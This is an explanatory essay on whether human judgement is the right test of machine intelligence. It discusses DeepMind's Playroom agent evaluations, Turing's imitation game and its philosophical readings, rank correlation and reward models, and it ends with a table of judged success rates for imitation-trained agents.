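# Human judgement as the test of intelligent behaviour, and what could replace it

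## What "we'll know it when we see it" claims

Human judgement is a common way to find out whether a machine behaves intelligently. A person interacts with the machine, or watches a recording of it, and judges how good, sensible or intelligent its behaviour was, without a fixed rule. Researchers use such judgements when they cannot define success in advance. Chess does not need a human judge, because a few lines of code can determine who won. It is harder to write code that checks whether a machine has followed the instruction "put the ball close to the box", although a small child could carry it out.

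The request to put the ball near the box comes from *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), an article by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, about agents (programs that act for themselves) that follow people's instructions in a simulated house. Suppose a programmer has to write a rule that decides whether an agent has done what the speaker asked. If the rule favours the smallest distance, the best place for the ball is inside the box, but DeepMind pointed out that the speaker probably wanted it next to the box. If the rule excludes the inside and requires the ball to touch the box, it accepts a ball balanced on the lid and rejects one lying a hand's width away, which nobody in the room would complain about. A fixed distance also fails, because what counts as near depends on the object and its surroundings. One metre is close for a toy chest in a large room, but it takes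 in the whole desk around a matchbox and is far too strict for a shipping container in a yard.

Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues used the one-metre rule in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). They set the task "Put an X near a Y" in a simulated playroom and scored an attempt as a success if an X came within one metre of a Y at any moment, so carrying the ball past the box on the way to somewhere else counted. People who tried the task without feedback succeeded by this rule only 65% of the time. Some of that shortfall may be clumsiness, but Abramson and colleagues also noted that the players' own sense of having finished did not always match the programmed one. "Lift" is no easier to define than "near". In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), several of the same researchers remarked that a programmer has to decide exactly how high counts as lifting, and how much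 that height should change with the object.

A programmer could keep patching the rule to require that the ball be at rest, outside the box, and at a distance scaled to the box's size. But if the speaker has just said "I keep tripping over these toys", the ball should go inside the box. The right response depends on the situation and the conversation. In this debate, "meaningful" behaviour is behaviour that makes sense to another participant as a response to both. It need not match what the speaker had in mind. In one exchange between two people in the playroom, the first looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the second to lift the object next to the magenta table. The second found a blue keyboard beside the table and lifted that. Abramson and colleagues counted the exchange as a success, but a rule that checked for the aeroplane would have failed it.

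This shows that short hand-written rules soon meet cases they don't cover, but it doesn't prove that no rule could work. People don't agree perfectly either. When several raters labelled the same recordings of people carrying out instructions, about 88% of the individual labels matched the majority's. Some of the disagreement was over what counts as "near" and some was probably inattention, but the researchers did not try to separate the two.

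### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "we'll know it when we see it" comes from an American obscenity case. In 1964 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a cinema manager who had shown Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*, according to MTSU's *Jacobellis v. Ohio (1964)*. Justice Potter Stewart doubted that he could ever define hard-core pornography and wrote, "But I know it when I see it". The Court adopted written criteria in 1973, but one of them, whether the material is "patently offensive", still depends on community values, according to UMKC's *Regulation of Obscenity*.

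Applied to AI, the phrase is a forecast that we will recognise an intelligent machine when we meet one, even though we may never define it. Not everyone accepts this. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, complained in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, is too poorly defined for anyone to have a reliable way of identifying it. *A Definition of AGI* responds by supplying a definition that researchers can quantify. People who accept the forecast may mean any of three things by it, and the evidence bears on each differently.

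On the boldest reading, human response is part of what intelligence is. Intelligence would then be a response-dependent concept, meaning that it applies to a thing partly because of how suitable observers respond to it, as many philosophers hold of "red". Some readers find this idea in Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test machines by conversation. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) offers a related definition, in which a system counts as intelligent in a concept such as "Ghibli-style images" if judges cannot reliably tell its images from real examples, within a small tolerance. The judges can be "automated critics" as well as humans, so the definition still depends on an observer, but not necessarily a human one.

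This reading concerns suitable observers in good conditions, so catching judges in mistakes would not refute it, just as a tomato is still red in a dark cellar. A discovery like the one made about heat would refute it. People once had only their hands to judge heat by, and a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one on the same morning. A thermometer gives both the same temperature, and we trust it over our hands. If researchers found a similar quantity for intelligence, and it explained enough that people trusted it over even their most careful verdicts, human responses would turn out to be a symptom of intelligence, not part of it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers a candidate. It treats a person's verdict as a rough estimate made in three steps. The person first dismisses things with obviously little capacity, such as rivers and rocks, then looks at how many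 different correct responses the rest can give, and finally checks whether each response is new or rephrases an earlier one. Proposing such a quantity is easier than showing that it explains enough for people to trust it over their own judgement.

On a more modest reading, a machine is intelligent or not regardless of whether anybody notices, but only a judge of roughly human ability can detect intelligence in open-ended behaviour, where nobody has listed the tasks in advance. One reason to think so, given by Abramson and colleagues, is that anyone who built a device able to evaluate every possible interaction with an agent would already have built human-level AI. A test, or a judge well below human level, would refute this reading if it could reliably evaluate behaviour on tasks its makers never foresaw.

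That argument doesn't require the judge to be a person. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge is an AI agent. It enters a simulated world as a participant, talks to the agent under test, plans its next probe from what it has seen, and returns a verdict of pass, fail or insufficient evidence. If such a judge proves sound, then people aren't the only ones who can do the job. The job might still take human-level ability, unless the judging model falls well short of that.

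Many people who use the phrase mean something weaker still, that human judges are the best instrument available so far, just as a smith's eye for the colour of hot iron was the best way to judge its temperature before the pyrometer. Any better instrument would refute this claim, but "better" needs a standard. Sometimes events supply one, as when a program crashes or a bridge holds. They don't for the ball and the box, so the natural standard there is the combined verdict of many careful judges. A test that matches the majority of fifty judges more often than a single judge does is a better instrument than a single judge, but by this standard it could never be better than the fifty together.

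The differences matter because a finding can refute one of these claims and barely affect another. Evidence that tired raters contradict themselves weakens the case for using people as a measuring instrument, but it doesn't change what intelligence means. A machine that predicted human verdicts perfectly wouldn't weaken the boldest reading either, since an instrument that measures light can predict which things people will call red without changing what "red" means.

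### Measuring a judgement

Arguments over human judges use a few terms from measurement. Reliability is how far repeated judgements, or different judges, agree. Validity is how far a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Suppose two judges watch the same ten attempts at the ball-and-box request and both pass the same four. Their reliability is perfect, but their validity is poor if the people who made the requests were happy with eight of the ten and the judges passed fewer because both assumed that "close" means "touching". Adding a third judge with the same assumption would not help. Low reliability also limits how valid individual verdicts can be, because if the two judges had contradicted each other on half the attempts, at least one of them would have been wrong each time.

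Because human judges are slow and costly, researchers often use a proxy measure, a cheaper quantity that takes the place of the judgement they care about. The usual check on a proxy is to see whether it puts systems in the same order as people do. Rank correlation expresses the match as a number from -1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. Suppose human judges and a cheap test each rank five systems:

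| System | Rank by human judges | Rank by cheap test | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The most common version, Spearman's, adds up the squared differences, here 4, and for $n$ systems without ties computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times (\text{sum of squared differences})}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

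A correlation like 0.8 is often reassuring with good reason, but it can hide the one error that matters. If the test had swapped only A and B, the two best systems, the correlation would rise to 0.9, yet a team choosing between them would pick the wrong one. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores. A test that passes every system on more than 90% of tasks can have a perfect rank correlation with judges who pass none of them on more than half.

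Plain accuracy can also mislead when almost every attempt succeeds. Raters in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* marked about 93% of the recordings of people following instructions as successes. If 93 of 100 recordings are successes, an automatic judge that labels every recording a success is right 93% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of successes labelled correctly and the share of failures labelled correctly. This judge gets 100% of the successes and none of the failures, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A second judge that correctly labels 80 of the 93 successes and 5 of the 7 failures has a lower plain accuracy, at 85%, but a higher balanced accuracy, at about 79%, because it can detect failures.

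### Ways of asking for a verdict

The same person can give different verdicts depending on how the researcher asks. In interactive evaluation, the judge interacts with the system live and chooses what to ask as the exchange goes on. A judge who suspects that a robot grabs whichever ball is nearest can roll a different ball closer and repeat the request. But this freedom means that no two judges set quite the same test. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that people also tend to give somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which makes it harder to compare weak agents with strong ones.

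Observational evaluation means judging a recording or a finished output without taking part. It is quicker, since the judge can skip through a video, and several judges can look at exactly the same behaviour. However, a suspicious judge can't test the behaviour by intervening, for example by moving a ball.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. People often find this easier than giving marks out of ten, and it works well when the two are alike, such as two summaries of one article, but badly when they are not. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that two free-form sessions, each with its own room, conversation and tasks, had too little in common for a useful comparison. DeepMind's team instead asked raters to mark moments of progress or error within a single session, and treated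 each mark as a preference between an earlier moment and a later one.

Preferences of this kind are the raw material for a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings, whose predictions researchers then use to train another system. In a common form the model gives each piece of behaviour a score $U$, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula

$$P(\text{a person prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

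fits the choices people actually made. Equal scores predict an even split. If A leads by 1, the formula predicts that people prefer A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by 3, about 95%. The second system then learns by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, to behave in ways that earn high scores. Nobody has to write a rule for "close" at any point, because the model picks up whatever pattern lies in the examples that people judged. Its score is still a proxy measure, however, and the system in training is now working to raise it.

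There are four competing views. One is that human response is part of what intelligence means, and another is that human interaction is the only adequate test of open-ended behaviour. Other researchers disagree with both, arguing either that explicit tests should replace human judgement or that trained models can stand in for people. The views differ on how reliable human judges are, whether scores keep tracking human judgement once developers build systems to score well, and what people can judge in work beyond their own ability.

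## The view that human response is part of what intelligence means

The best-known source for this view is the work of Alan Turing. In 1948 he wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for Britain's National Physical Laboratory and headed its last section "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to see intelligence in it. So one person may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. For example, a machine that never loses at noughts and crosses seems clever to people who haven't seen the short list of replies it works from.

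Turing then described a small experiment that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020), counts as the first version of his test. It uses a "paper machine", a person who carries out a chess program by hand with pencil and paper. A rather poor chess player plays against an opponent in another room, who is either a second poor player or the paper machine. Turing wrote that the first player might find it hard to tell which, and that he had done a rougher version of the experiment himself. He wanted to know how the opponent seemed to the person playing it, not how many games the program won.

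### The rules of the imitation game

Two years later Turing replaced chess with conversation. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" He thought it absurd to settle this by studying how people use the words, since that would turn it into a matter for a Gallup poll, and he put a game in its place:

1. A man, a woman and an interrogator take part. The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y.
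2. The interrogator puts questions to X and Y, and they type their answers so that their voices give nothing away.
3. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best plan is probably to tell the truth.
4. The interrogator says which of the two is the man and which is the woman.
5. A computer now takes the man's part and a human being takes the woman's. The interrogator has to say which is the human.

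The new question is whether the interrogator chooses wrongly as often with the computer as with the man. If interrogators choose wrongly in 30 of 100 games between a man and a woman, a computer does well by fooling them in at least 30 of 100.

The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator requests a sonnet, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent takes half a minute to add the numbers and is wrong by 100, as a person might be. An instant, correct answer would reveal that the respondent was a computer.

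Turing left much of the scoring open, including the length and number of games. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Some writers take those figures as the pass mark, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, while others require the machine to do better than chance or compare it with the man, as above.

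Turing changed the format again for a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, recorded on 10 January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. In this version, each member of a jury questions one hidden player, which may be a person or a machine. Turing said the questioners should not be experts about machines. He also saw a weakness in the format, because jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without thinking properly.

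### Three readings of the test

Turing never spelled out why doing well in this game should count as thinking, and philosophers have supplied three explanations.

Most readers have taken Turing to be a behaviourist, who held that thinking is just behaving in the right way. The philosopher Ned Block gave this reading its standard form in 1981, when he described the test as treating intelligence as a disposition to give sensible verbal replies to whatever anyone says. On this reading, the interrogator is only a means of checking the replies.

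The philosopher James Moor defended an inductive reading of the test. He argued that we believe other people think because this is part of our best explanation of what they do, and that a machine that passed a rigorous test would give us similar grounds for believing it had the right kind of inner processing. This evidence could be overturned, for example if we learned that a person had secretly typed the machine's answers.

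Proudfoot rejects both readings in favour of a response-dependent one. Suppose a machine does well in many long games, and engineers then discover that it works in an unexpected way. For Moor, this could be a reason to withdraw the verdict that it thinks. A behaviourist would ignore the discovery because the behaviour was right. It makes no difference on Proudfoot's reading either, because the interrogators' response has already met Turing's standard for thinking.

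Response-dependent accounts usually follow a general schema:

> x is F if and only if suitable observers judge x to be F in suitable conditions.

For "red", the suitable observers might be people with normal sight, and the suitable conditions might be ordinary daylight. Anyone using the schema has to describe both without assuming the answer. If "suitable observers" just means people who are good at spotting intelligence, the schema is true of intelligence, but a matching schema is equally true of gold or tax fraud, and it explains nothing about any of them.

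Proudfoot finds the missing descriptions in Turing's own texts. The observer is an average interrogator with no expert knowledge of machines, and the condition is an imitation game with no limit on its subject. Her version of Turing's criterion is, in slightly simplified form:

> A computer x is intelligent if, in the actual world, x appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

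This criterion is weaker than the general schema because it uses "if" rather than "if and only if", so a machine that fails may still be intelligent. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. A machine that refused to lie would also fail, since the interrogator could just ask whether it was a machine. The words "in the actual world" limit the criterion to machines that could really exist.

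Proudfoot's criterion also uses "appears intelligent" in a special sense, because it counts passing for a person as one way of appearing intelligent. The game measures only whether a machine can pass for a person, since the interrogator decides which player is human and never whether any player is intelligent. An interrogator could be impressed by how well and how fast a machine writes, and correctly identify it because no person writes like that.

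### How well the reading fits Turing

Proudfoot argues partly from the design of the game. A behaviourist could simply have given the computer a set of problems to solve, with no apparent need to hide the players, add a human contestant or make the computer deceive someone. These features make sense in an experiment on the interrogator's response. Hiding the machine stops its appearance from influencing that response, and the human contestant gives the interrogator something to compare the machine with.

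The design doesn't settle the matter, though, because someone who saw the interrogator purely as an instrument might choose much the same one. If nobody can list the tasks in advance, it is reasonable to have a person make up questions on the spot, and including a human contestant shows how often the interrogator fails to identify a real person. Similarly, a wine merchant who wants to know whether a cheap bottle matches an expensive one hides the labels from the taster, but doesn't assume that the taster's opinion is what makes the wine good.

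Turing's own words are better evidence. The 1948 passage gives the observer's state of mind as much weight as the properties of the object, which is hard to reconcile with behaviourism. Proudfoot cites the radio discussion against the inductive reading. In it, Newman remarked that, as he understood the test, nobody was allowed to "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". Proudfoot reports that Turing agreed, although other accounts say only that he didn't object. Turing also said that once we see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking.

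Turing treated free will similarly. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer in the 1840s, held that such a machine could never originate anything. Turing asked instead whether a machine could surprise us. He admitted that machines often surprised him only because he had done his sums carelessly, which proved nothing. But if a machine that had learned from examples did something interesting that its teacher had not foreseen, he was inclined to credit the machine with originating it, as a teacher would credit a pupil.

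Some scholars, including Peter Millican, read "emotional" as a warning that our assumptions colour our judgements of intelligence and that we should guard against this. Proudfoot rejects this reading, and had already pointed out in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (2014) that Turing used the word in several ways. He called some objections to thinking machines "purely emotional", meaning that no argument would move the people who made them. Elsewhere he applied the word, half in jest, to the reward and punishment signals that train a simple machine. On Proudfoot's account, "emotional concept" is Turing's technical term for what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, and it does not imply prejudice. This seems the more natural reading of the 1948 passage, since Turing followed it with an experiment in which the observer's reaction is the result.

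### Could all the judges be wrong?

The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), agrees that Turing held a response-dependent view but thinks Proudfoot attributes the wrong kind to Turing. Wheeler distinguishes two models, and colour is an example that illustrates the difference.

On the transparency model, being red just means looking red to people with normal sight in normal light. One person can be mistaken because of colour blindness or a bad lamp. But if everyone with normal sight sees a tomato as red in normal light, they can't all be wrong, because there is no further fact for them to miss.

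On the reference-fixing model, the way things look only tells us what we are talking about. "Red" would name whatever property of surfaces usually causes them to look red, and scientists could find out what that property is. Something could then look red to everyone in perfect light without being red, because it lacked the property. Wheeler's own example is water. People first picked it out as the clear, tasteless, wet stuff, but being H₂O turned out to be what makes something water. A liquid could look and taste exactly like water without being water, just as fool's gold looks like gold but isn't, and an odd sample of H₂O could fail to look like water.

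On the transparency model, the verdict of average interrogators in a proper game settles whether a machine is intelligent. On the reference-fixing model, their verdict is provisional, because they only pick out the machine as a likely case, and whether it is intelligent depends on an underlying nature that they can't see. Wheeler suggests that this nature would be a computational profile, a pattern of information processing that might run equally well in brain tissue or silicon. If engineers found that a successful machine lacked this profile, we could say that every interrogator had been wrong.

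Proudfoot declined to choose between the models and thought it anachronistic to ask which of them Turing held. Wheeler replies that she has chosen in practice, since she argues that no facts about a machine's inner processing could make it intelligent. Wheeler also thinks the transparency model gives a strange account of experts. Turing kept experts out of the game because people who understand a machine tend to deny that it is intelligent, and he surely thought some of those denials were mistaken. The reference-fixing model allows the expert to be wrong about the machine itself, whereas on the transparency model the expert's only mistake is to disagree with the novice.

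This is a good argument about experts but a less certain one about Turing. Someone who believed in a hidden nature of intelligence should welcome its discovery, as chemists welcomed the discovery that water is H₂O. But Turing expected people to stop calling something intelligent once they saw how it worked. He even said one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. He may only have been describing a human weakness, but these remarks don't suggest that a computational profile would settle whether something is intelligent.

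The choice between the models matters more for the claim that human judgement can't be replaced, because only the transparency model makes it irreplaceable in principle. On the reference-fixing model, human response explains how the word "intelligence" got its meaning, but we could still use a good enough theory to overrule every human judge, as we used thermometers to overrule judgements of temperature made by touch.

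Wheeler raises circularity as a threat to that model, without claiming that it is fatal. We can explain "red" by people's sensations without circularity, because a sensation of red is not itself a red thing. But judging that a machine is intelligent takes intelligence, so explaining intelligence by such judgements seems circular. This doesn't undermine the test itself, since an organiser can recruit average adults without a theory of intelligence, but it is more of a problem for the claim that the test shows what intelligence is.

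### Block's lookup table

Block's 1981 objection was aimed at behaviourism, but it also challenges any view that judges intelligence only by appearances. Block imagined a machine containing a table of every possible conversation up to a fixed length. Programmers have written a sensible reply to each thing the interrogator might say first, then to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on to the end. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. In Block's opinion it would have the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would talk as well as the people who wrote the table.

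The standard reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If an interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, 50 turns would produce 10<sup>150</sup> sequences, and the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that the computer scientist Drew McDermott put the table at about 10<sup>22,278</sup> entries for 50 exchanges. Block himself conceded that the machine is logically but not physically possible. Since Proudfoot's criterion covers only the actual world, a machine that can't exist there is no counterexample. This restriction isn't arbitrary. Philosophers writing about colour often limit their accounts to the actual world too, and Turing and Newman had discussed in 1952 how a program that tried every possible game of chess would take thousands of millions of years to run.

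So the lookup table doesn't refute the criterion as Proudfoot words it, but part of Block's objection still holds. Most people who hear about the table feel that it would lack intelligence because of how it works, and their reaction has little to do with its size. The transparency model can rule the case out but can't explain this feeling. The reference-fixing model can explain it, since the table would lack the right inner profile. Also, showing that one very crude method is impossible doesn't prove that every method that could fool interrogators involves intelligence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the laws of physics may allow other ways of merely simulating intelligence.

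Some philosophers deny that the table would be stupid. It does process information, though very inefficiently, and McDermott argues that it could be computationally equivalent to a very clever program. The table would be larger than the universe, so intuitions about its intelligence are probably weak evidence either way.

### The gullible interrogator

Machines easily fool people. Users of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that mostly turned their own remarks into questions, sometimes felt that it understood them. If fooling someone is enough to make a machine intelligent, a machine could become intelligent just by talking to a gullible person.

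Proudfoot answers that one person's reaction in ordinary life doesn't count. The interrogator in the game knows that one of the players is a machine and is trying to identify it. Questioning both players at once also helps, because an interrogator who tends to see a mind in everything will see one in the human player too, and over enough games this tendency should affect both players equally. In early runs of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, judges had the opposite tendency and would rather call a person a machine than be fooled by a program.

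Playing many games with many interrogators corrects for an unusually gullible judge or a lucky program, but not for gullibility in the average person. A program might fool almost everyone for five minutes even though most of them would see through it in an hour. On the transparency model, whether that program is intelligent depends on which length of game counts as suitable, and Turing never chose one. The natural choice is a game long enough for people to find out what the machine is really like, but that assumes there is something to find out apart from their response, and any other choice looks arbitrary. This seems to be the most serious problem for the transparency model. Colour theorists hardly face it, because a tomato that looks red for five minutes in daylight doesn't usually look green after an hour.

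The reference-fixing model avoids the problem because, under it, average interrogators may be wrong after five minutes, an hour or a year. Longer games are then better simply because they supply more evidence.

### A matter of opinion?

Another complaint is that the view makes intelligence a matter of opinion. Bernardo Gonçalves, a historian of Turing's work, argues that a scientific judgement should depend only on the properties an instrument measures in the object. A concept that depends on observers would give engineers no guidance, and they would do better to build machines that deceive than machines that learn.

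Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, answers that this is only one idea of objectivity. If "objective" means independent of all minds, then the criterion is subjective, as a response-dependent account of colour would be. But a judgement can also be objective if it is free from personal bias. The game is designed to achieve this by hiding the machine, giving it a human rival and using an average interrogator. Proudfoot follows the philosopher Ian Hacking's suggestion to stop arguing about the word "objective" and look for particular faults, such as ignoring evidence or judging on a whim, and she finds that Gonçalves has not shown any such fault in the criterion. A test can show engineers that they have succeeded without showing them how to succeed. There is also no reason to expect that a chatbot with canned remarks would do better in an unrestricted game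 than a machine that learns.

Shlomo Danziger, another interpreter of Turing, goes further than Proudfoot and thinks that society decides whether machines are intelligent. On his account, success in the game matters only because it helps bring people in general to see machines as intelligent. Proudfoot points out that this fits poorly with Turing's contempt for the Gallup poll. Turing also expected people to admit that a machine could do something and then say that they wouldn't call it thinking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter responded similarly when the computer Deep Blue won a game against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996, saying that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. If society's opinion were the standard, a machine could stop being intelligent whenever people became used to it.

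Proudfoot's replies do distinguish her criterion from an opinion poll. If a thousand people who have never spoken to a machine all agree that it can't think, the criterion gives their opinion no weight. But the average interrogator changes over time, because people who talk to chatbots every day learn how chatbots write. The same program could fool average interrogators in one decade and be obvious to those of the next, and the phrase "in the actual world" leaves open which decade counts. Proudfoot could tie the standard to the people of a particular time, but she would then need a reason for preferring them. She therefore rebuts the objection that her view makes intelligence a matter of *individual* opinion, but not the objection that it makes intelligence vary with the public's experience of machines.

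### Making the judgement mutual

In Turing's game, only the interrogator judges. Fintan Mallory, in *In Defence of a Reciprocal Turing Test* (2020), thinks this leaves out something important. The only ability Turing takes for granted in the interrogator is telling a thinking being from something that doesn't think, and he never tests the machine for it. Mallory compares intelligence with friendship. Someone is your friend only if they also regard you as one, whereas a tomato can be red without seeing anything as red.

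Mallory's alternative resembles speed dating. People and machines hold private conversations in pairs, in two rounds of five minutes, and can refer in the second round to what they learned in the first. At the end everybody says which of the others were human. With *n* participants this takes 5*n*(*n* − 1) minutes if only one pair talks at a time, or two and a half hours for six. The organisers then look for two patterns in the verdicts:

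- **Symmetry:** if Anna recognises the machine as a thinker, the machine should recognise Anna.
- **Transitivity:** if the machine recognises Anna, and Anna recognises Ben, the machine should recognise Ben.

If Anna and a machine each recognised the other as a thinker, the machine would satisfy symmetry with her, but it would fail transitivity if it took Ben for a chatbot. An automatic filter that perfectly told people from machines would also fail the test, because nobody would recognise the filter as a thinker. Toby Walsh, in *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), also proposes that humans and machines judge each other, and argues that this makes the test more robust against simple deceptions.

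Mallory adds that anyone who satisfies both conditions must also recognise themselves. If the machine recognises Anna and Anna recognises the machine, then by transitivity the machine recognises itself. Mallory accepts that this pattern of verdicts doesn't prove that the machine is self-aware, and treats self-recognition as the best explanation of how a participant could keep track of its own claims and everybody else's.

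The mutual test is harder to pass by trickery, since the machine has to ask questions for a purpose and draw conclusions from the answers. But the organisers still have to decide whose judgement counts. Five chatbots that recognised one another and rejected every human would satisfy both conditions within their own group, and so would the five humans who rejected them. The organisers couldn't say which group was right without first trusting someone's judgement. People have also refused to recognise other people as fully rational, and those who refused often agreed closely with one another.

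### Creativity by agreement

Psychologists have used a version of this view as a working method for more than forty years. Teresa Amabile, a psychologist who studies creativity, wanted to compare the creativity of work that people produced under different conditions, but nobody could state a rule for recognising a creative collage or poem. In 1982 she published the consensual assessment technique, which counts a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. For example, artists judge collages and poets judge poems.

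The researcher first needs a task that allows many different answers but doesn't depend much on special skill. In one of Amabile's tasks, children received the same set of paper shapes, with glue and a sheet of card, and made a "silly" design. Drawing a portrait would work badly, because practised children would score well even if they had no ideas. The judges then rate every product independently, with no training, discussion or supplied definition of creativity. They compare the products with one another rather than with the great works of the field, and each judge sees them in a different random order. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and how much they like the piece, so that the researcher can check whether they were using "creative" to mean "neat" or "pretty".

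Everything then depends on reliability. If the judges' ratings don't agree, the researcher can't use them, since on this definition there is no hidden score for the judges to have missed. Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.7 for the panel as a whole. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* judges when the typical correlation between any two of them is *r*:

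$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With ten judges and a correlation of only 0.3 between pairs, *R* is 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. With two such judges it is 0.46. A panel can therefore easily meet the requirement even though any two members often disagree, because individual quirks cancel out in the average. "The judges agree" means that another panel of the same kind would probably produce a similar ranking, not that the judges see the same thing in each collage.

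Amabile's technique measures the reliability of its judges, which Turing's game does not. An error rate of 30% could mean that every interrogator is fooled three times in ten, or that three interrogators in ten are fooled every time and the rest never. These suggest very different things about the machine, and a study of reliability would tell them apart. Turing excluded people who knew about machines because he feared their knowledge would spoil their response, while Amabile wanted judges who knew about art because she thought knowledge improved theirs. The schema allows either choice and includes no way to decide between them.

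The judges on a reliable panel can still all make the same mistake, like the two who both took "close" to mean "touching". Suppose ten painters trained in the same tradition all mark down a collage because it leaves half the card empty. On a strict reading of Amabile's definition, they are right and the collage isn't creative. If a later generation admires it, that reading implies that the collage became creative in the meantime, whereas most people would say that the first panel missed something.

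## The view that only human interaction can test open-ended behaviour

Anyone who thinks the ten painters missed something believes that the collage had a quality they failed to detect. On this view, human judges are a kind of instrument, and what matters is how well they detect that quality. The next view also treats people as instruments, but holds that only people can test open-ended behaviour, and that they have to interact with a machine themselves to find out how good it is.

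### The oracle argument

DeepMind's case for this view is the argument, mentioned earlier, that a device able to evaluate any interaction would amount to human-level AI. The researchers called this device an oracle in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* and spent only a couple of sentences on the argument. With the missing steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. To replace human judges completely, a machine would have to evaluate any interaction correctly, including interactions nobody had planned for.
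2. Evaluating any interaction takes as much understanding as taking part in it.
3. A machine with that much understanding would be human-level AI.
4. Nobody has built human-level AI.
5. So no machine can yet replace human judges completely.

No person meets the standard in Step 1 either. Someone who speaks only English can't judge a conversation in Finnish, and few people can judge an argument about tax law. If human judges are acceptable despite these gaps, a machine with gaps might be acceptable too, as long as it makes fewer mistakes than people do on the interactions that matter to the researcher.

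The word "any" also limits the argument, which doesn't apply to a restricted set of tasks, such as winning at chess or naming the colour of a toy. A short program may judge those perfectly well. A researcher who only wants to know which of two agents is better can use a judge that is often wrong about single attempts, provided its mistakes don't favour either agent.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the judge must be capable, not that it must be human. Step 4 also gets weaker as machines improve. Nor does the argument show that the judge must take part in the interaction, since a judge could just as well watch a recording.

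Step 2 is true of understanding but not of skill. To judge whether a player fetched the right toy when somebody asked for "the other one", you have to work out which toy the speaker meant, just as the player had to. But you can judge some skills without having them, since someone who can't ride a bicycle can still see when a rider falls off.

There is another route from the oracle to human-level AI. An agent could try things at random and keep whatever the oracle approved of. The researchers explained why this would be very slow. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, a single verdict of success or failure can carry at most

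$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time. When it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it is about 0.011 bits, and a judge would have to watch about a thousand attempts before seeing a success. So an oracle would give its owner a way of building human-level AI, but possibly a hopelessly slow one. For the same reason, DeepMind trained its agents to imitate people before asking anyone to judge them.

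### Setters and solvers in the Playroom

The experiments took place in the Playroom, a simulated L-shaped room with toys and furniture. One person, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around, and typed a request in their own words. Another person, the solver, tried to carry it out. The 24 basic prompts sometimes came with an extra instruction, such as to refer to objects by colour, and each episode lasted up to two minutes. The researchers collected 610,608 episodes, about two years of play. In these, setters typed 320,144 different requests and questions, too many for anyone to have written a separate rule for each.

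The simplest agent learned only to predict what a person would do next. Better agents had extra training that linked words to what was in view. The researchers also trained a second network to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent, and rewarded the agent when this network classified its behaviour as human. This was much like an imitation game with a machine as the interrogator. The best agent spent half of this reward-based training responding to requests replayed from human episodes.

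The researchers evaluated these agents in four ways:

- **Log probability** measures how well an agent predicts what people did in recordings that its training left out.
- **Scripted tasks** have a fixed form and an automatic check. There were six: going to an object, lifting one, positioning one near another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something was in the room.
- **Observational evaluation** had raters watch recordings of an agent responding to a replayed human setter. The researchers collected roughly 10,000 labelled episodes for each agent.
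- **Interactive evaluation** had people give the agent requests live, which produced 27,895 labelled episodes across four agents.

Human raters gave the solvers these success rates in observational evaluation:

| Solver | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 20% |
| Imitation with extra training on words and images | 37% |
| The same, with reward for seeming human | 47% |
| The same, with practice on replayed requests (best agent) | 57% |
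| People | over 90% |

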